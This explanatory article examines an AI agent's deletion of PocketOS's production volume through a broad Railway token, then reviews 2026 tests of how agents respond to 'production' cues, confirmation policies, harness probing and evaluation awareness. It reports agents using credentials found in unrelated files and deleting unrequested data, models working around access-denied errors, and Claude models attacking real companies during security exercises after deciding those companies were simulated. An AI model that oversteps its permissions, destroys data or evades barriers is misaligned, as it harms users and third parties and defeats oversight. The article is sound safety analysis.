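Railway promised to show users more clearly what each token can access when they create it. It also encourages developers to connect agents through its MCP server, which gives AI tools a fixed set of Railway operations and doesn't require a token stored on disk. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may access, but a project can contain both staging and production, so this choice may not keep the agent out of production. Abdelwahab claims that the fixed set of operations makes it impossible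 for an agent to "go rogue", but reports no tests of this.

Neither announcement says that the API now requires callers to specify an environment when they delete a volume. The main change makes a mistaken deletion easier to reverse, but an agent could still send the same request.

### A misreading or missing limits?

Abdelwahab argues that a person knows production and staging are different "even when the API treats them the same", but an agent often does not. Crane blames Cursor for failing to enforce its safety rules, but considers Railway's failures worse because its API allowed the deletion without a confirmation or an environment check. Computing reports that many people on X thought PocketOS shared the blame.

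The evidence that limits were missing is stronger than the evidence that the agent misread the environment, which is mostly the agent's own later statement. Crane and Railway agree that one request with a broad token deleted the volume immediately, and the same request from a person or script would have had the same result.

Missing limits do not explain why the agent tried to delete anything, though. It used a token it had found in an unrelated file and deleted data that nobody had asked it to delete. Both choices would have been wrong even if the volume had belonged only to staging. If the agent had asked Crane about the credential mismatch, it would have avoided the accident without knowing anything about Railway's environments.

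Crane also incorrectly claims that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to one environment. Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens with that limit in August 2025, though Abdelwahab admits that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint that tokens cannot be limited to one kind of operation is more accurate, since Railway describes no such limit for account, workspace or project tokens.

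The difference matters because a narrower token would have helped only if it had the right kind of limit:

| Change | Likely effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| A project token for staging | Blocks it if the volume exists only in production |
| A project token for production | Allows it |
| A token that can only manage domains | Blocks it |
| A 48-hour delay | Allows it, but PocketOS can undo it |

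Railway now advises users to choose the token with the narrowest scope that covers the task. PocketOS had created its token to manage custom domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, the narrowest token that would have worked was a project token for production. An agent that found that token could still have deleted the live volume.

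## How models respond to environment cues in tests

The published accounts of the PocketOS deletion do not show whether the word "staging" influenced the agent. A test could measure such an influence by giving an agent the same task many times and changing only the system's label. The closest tests from 2026 change the wording of the request or add a rule about asking permission, and most only count harmful actions. None changes only a hostname, variable or tag.

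### The same task with "production" in the request

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a staging release. They wrote 32 versions of each request and kept the files, tools and correct action the same. The versions differed in three ways:

- how clearly the request stated the action
- how precisely it identified the target, from a full name to a phrase such as "the old one"
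- whether it placed the work on a contained system or on a shared or production one, where a mistake would spread and could not be undone

The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without approval. After each run, a program compared the files and services with their earlier state to identify what the agent had changed.

Mentioning a shared or production system made little difference to whether the agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on a contained system and 64.0% on a shared or production one. OpenCode, in this table, is a coding agent that can use models from different companies:

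| Agent and model | Acted, contained system | Acted, shared or production system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | 46.1% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 47.4% | 48.8% |

When the agents acted, they changed a wrong object about as often on a contained system (37.3% of runs) as on a shared or production one (37.6%).

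These flat rates do not prove that the agents ignored the warning. The averages combine clear requests with vague ones, and carrying out a request in production can be correct if it names the exact target and action. The warning also appeared only in the request, so an agent that checked the container for signs of production would have found the same files as before.

How precisely the request identified the target mattered much more. Agents that acted changed a wrong object in 9.6% of runs when the request gave the target's full name, and in 75.1% when the description was vaguest. Agents also asked more questions as the target became less clear, but they didn't consistently ask more when the request mentioned production. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask about, such as which branch the user means, while a dangerous setting doesn't.

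Agents acted on 72.3% of the clearest requests and 58.5% of the least clear. Some of the requests with unclear actions also contained production-like cues, but the wording became vaguer as the cues appeared, so the drop cannot be attributed to the cues alone.

Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The study's most prominent figure, 55.8–67.8%, counts only runs in which the agent acted. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and larger ones may respond differently to the word "production".

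### A written rule about when to ask

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's own models in realistic email, messaging, project management and sales applications. The tasks included ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is text that tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval.

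| Model | Any unintended outcome, without policy | With policy | Destructive action, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy had a large effect on the three GPT-5.6 models. One reason may be that it gave explicit instructions, whereas a model has to infer from the word "production" that it should be careful. The models and tasks differ too much from those of Ji and colleagues to confirm this. The policy didn't reduce every kind of harm, since Sol disrupted services in 0.8% of cases without it and 1.0% with it.

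In another of OpenAI's tests, models ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at their highest reasoning setting. Most of these situations had low stakes, but the models often worked around the error even though it is a more direct signal than a hostname.

### Tests that count harmful actions

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects. In 241 of them, the request was reasonable, but a README file, code comment or configuration file showed that carrying it out directly would be unsafe. The models broke a safety rule in 82.5% of the runs that counted. The rate was 63.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 66.5% for GPT-5.4 and 91.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

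Another 186 tasks tested whether models would take a risky shortcut when a safer path existed. The rate there was lower, at 68.3%, but the tasks were different, so the gap doesn't show that warnings make models more dangerous. Measuring the effect of a warning would require running the same task without it.

Hu and colleagues point out that resetting a database can be routine in development but catastrophic in production. Their 82.5% figure covers many kinds of warning, so it doesn't measure how often models ignore an environment's name. It also leaves out runs in which a model could have proceeded safely but failed or refused. These refusals would include false alarms about production, but the results don't separate them from ordinary failures.

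Some models recognized a danger only after causing damage. In one task, GPT-5.4 ran a database migration that deleted two tables, then read the script and stopped because of the risk. Tests therefore need to record when an agent inspects something, as well as whether it does.

*InfraBench* (2026) tested agents on infrastructure work and found far fewer destructive actions than SABER. Reviewers flagged 27 actions in the logs of 515 trials. Three were destructive operations on files, which included deleting live data from Cassandra, a database that keeps copies on several machines, and wiping one machine to make it rejoin the others after a network fault. Another 22 were attempts to probe the program that ran the test. The findings are not a complete record of the review, so there may have been more than three destructive operations. The difference from SABER is partly due to Hu and colleagues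 choosing tasks that each contain a hazard.

OpenAI measures one kind of damage, the loss of a user's own changes. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place.

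The same kind of test appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Avoided it and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, and trained GPT-5.6 not to need them. In this test, the sign of danger is the presence of someone else's work, and OpenAI doesn't describe any environment label. The test is therefore closer to checking a database's contents than to reading its name.

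Giving a model exact names does not always stop it from acting on the wrong machines. The security company NeuralTrust describes an incident from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 in which the model had permission to delete three named virtual machines. It could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking. The model should have taken the missing names as a sign that something was wrong with the request or that it was looking in the wrong place.

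Counting destructive commands can also exaggerate the harm. Salomon and colleagues describe two agents that dropped temporary tables in production. A security monitor could easily have flagged the agents' commands, but the review found that both deletions were authorized. A useful test therefore has to record what the user wanted and what the agent destroyed, as well as the command.

### A test that would isolate the label

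Researchers could run such a test with the invented shop. The request would always be "Delete last year's orders from the staging database", and the agent would always have the same tools, permissions and data. Only the markers would change:

| Version | Hostname | Tag on the database |
|---|---|---|
| Production | `db-7-prod` | `environment=production` |
| Staging | `db-7-staging` | `environment=staging` |
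| Unmarked | `db-7` | None |
| Conflicting | `db-7-staging` | `environment=production` |
| Conflicting, reversed | `db-7-prod` | `environment=staging` |

These versions either change the hostname and tag together or make them conflict. Further versions should contain only one marker each, to measure how much each marker contributes. Another could change only `NODE_ENV`, which doesn't describe the database, to see whether agents treat it as if it did.

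For every run, the researchers would record three things:

1. whether the agent deleted any orders
2. what it checked before the first deletion, such as the tag or the date of the newest order
3. whether it asked the user a question before that deletion

The log must also show whether the agent looked up the tag. Otherwise, an agent that saw `environment=production` and ignored it would look the same as one that never saw it.

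The data should vary independently of the markers. The database could contain recent orders from many customers in half of the runs and obvious test orders in the other half. An agent that deletes the realistic orders whenever the name contains "staging" is relying on the name. The test should also include requests to delete orders from production, because an agent that refuses all of them would avoid missing production but cause many false alarms.

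Such a test needs many runs because deletions may be rare. Suppose agents wrongly delete orders in 10% of runs with one label and 5% with another. Researchers would need about 430 independent runs per label to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate were 2.9% with one label, like Sol's rate of destructive actions, and half that with the other, they would need about 1,600 per label. Repeated runs of one task are not fully independent, so researchers would also need many different tasks. Agents may run checks or ask questions more often than they delete orders, which would make those behaviors easier to compare.

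### Signs that a scenario is artificial

A model may also behave differently if it realizes that the shop is invented. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can tell whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from deployment, meaning ordinary use. It tests this with different questions and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment.

Of the 503 chats, 315 are evaluations, while 145 of the 243 coding-agent sessions come from deployment. Someone who labeled every chat an evaluation and every coding session deployment would be right 62% of the time without reading any of them, so it is safer to compare models on chats and coding sessions separately.

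A judgment about a whole transcript doesn't show which detail revealed the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) uses more direct cues, telling the model in one set of instructions that it is being evaluated and in another that it is helping a real user. This can show how a model responds when it is told the setting, but not whether it would infer a test from a placeholder name, tidy data or an example domain.

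Neither method gives a rate for any of those details. To get one, researchers could replace `example.com` in a transcript with an ordinary domain, or "Acme" with a plausible company name, and ask the model the same question about each version. They could do the same with orders that arrive exactly one hour apart, changing them to arrive at irregular times.

Even a detail that reliably indicates a test during training can mislead a model in deployment. Suppose 60% of test scenarios and 5% of real systems have placeholder product names.

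| Where the model meets the detail | Share of systems that are tests | Chance of a test, given placeholder names |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 99% |
| Work for a company | 1% | 11% |

A model that learned the 99% figure in training and applied it in deployment would usually be wrong. A shop that opened yesterday might have ten tidy orders, half of them placed by its owner to test the checkout, and still be the only live copy.

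Signs of a test could make a model more careful, because they suggest that its actions will be graded. Its test results would then look better than its behavior on real systems. OpenAI warns readers to interpret Astra's alignment results together with the findings on its evaluation awareness, so a destructive-action rate of 0.0% may not carry over to real work. Signs of a test could also make a model less careful, because they suggest that nothing real is at stake.

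### Real companies mistaken for parts of an exercise

Claude models made that second mistake in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In six of those runs, Anthropic found that a Claude model had entered real systems, affecting three organizations.

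The runs were security exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. The testers told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, it did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the exercises with Anthropic.

In one incident, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched the domain of an active website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one and assumed it was the intended target. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it kept going. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

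In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, because it did not recognize the organizations that had issued the security certificates for its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. When outside systems later reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

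The date is a particularly poor sign of a simulation, because every correctly set clock showed 2026 at the time. A model's training data ends before its release, so the current date may look too late to be real. In the invented shop, the newest order was placed on 7 October 2026, minutes before the agent looked, which suggested that the database was live. A model that distrusts the year could instead take that order as evidence of a test.

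In the third incident, an internal research model also assumed at first that the real systems it reached were simulated. It later noticed that one of them was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the system was real and stopped, but it had already entered the system by then. The account was more informative than the system's appearance because it showed who owned the system.

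Anthropic notes that its newest model was the only one to stop after recognizing a real system, but warns that this was not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios, and the clue that led the newest one to stop may not have been available to the others. Anthropic was also reporting on its own models. It planned to release one transcript within a week and said it would work on releasing the others later. It was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

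Anthropic argues that a realistic target is not clear evidence that a system is real, because security exercises often include realistic details. It also thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. With a list of permitted hosts, a model wouldn't have to decide whether an unfamiliar company was real, because any host missing from the list would be off limits whether it was real or not.
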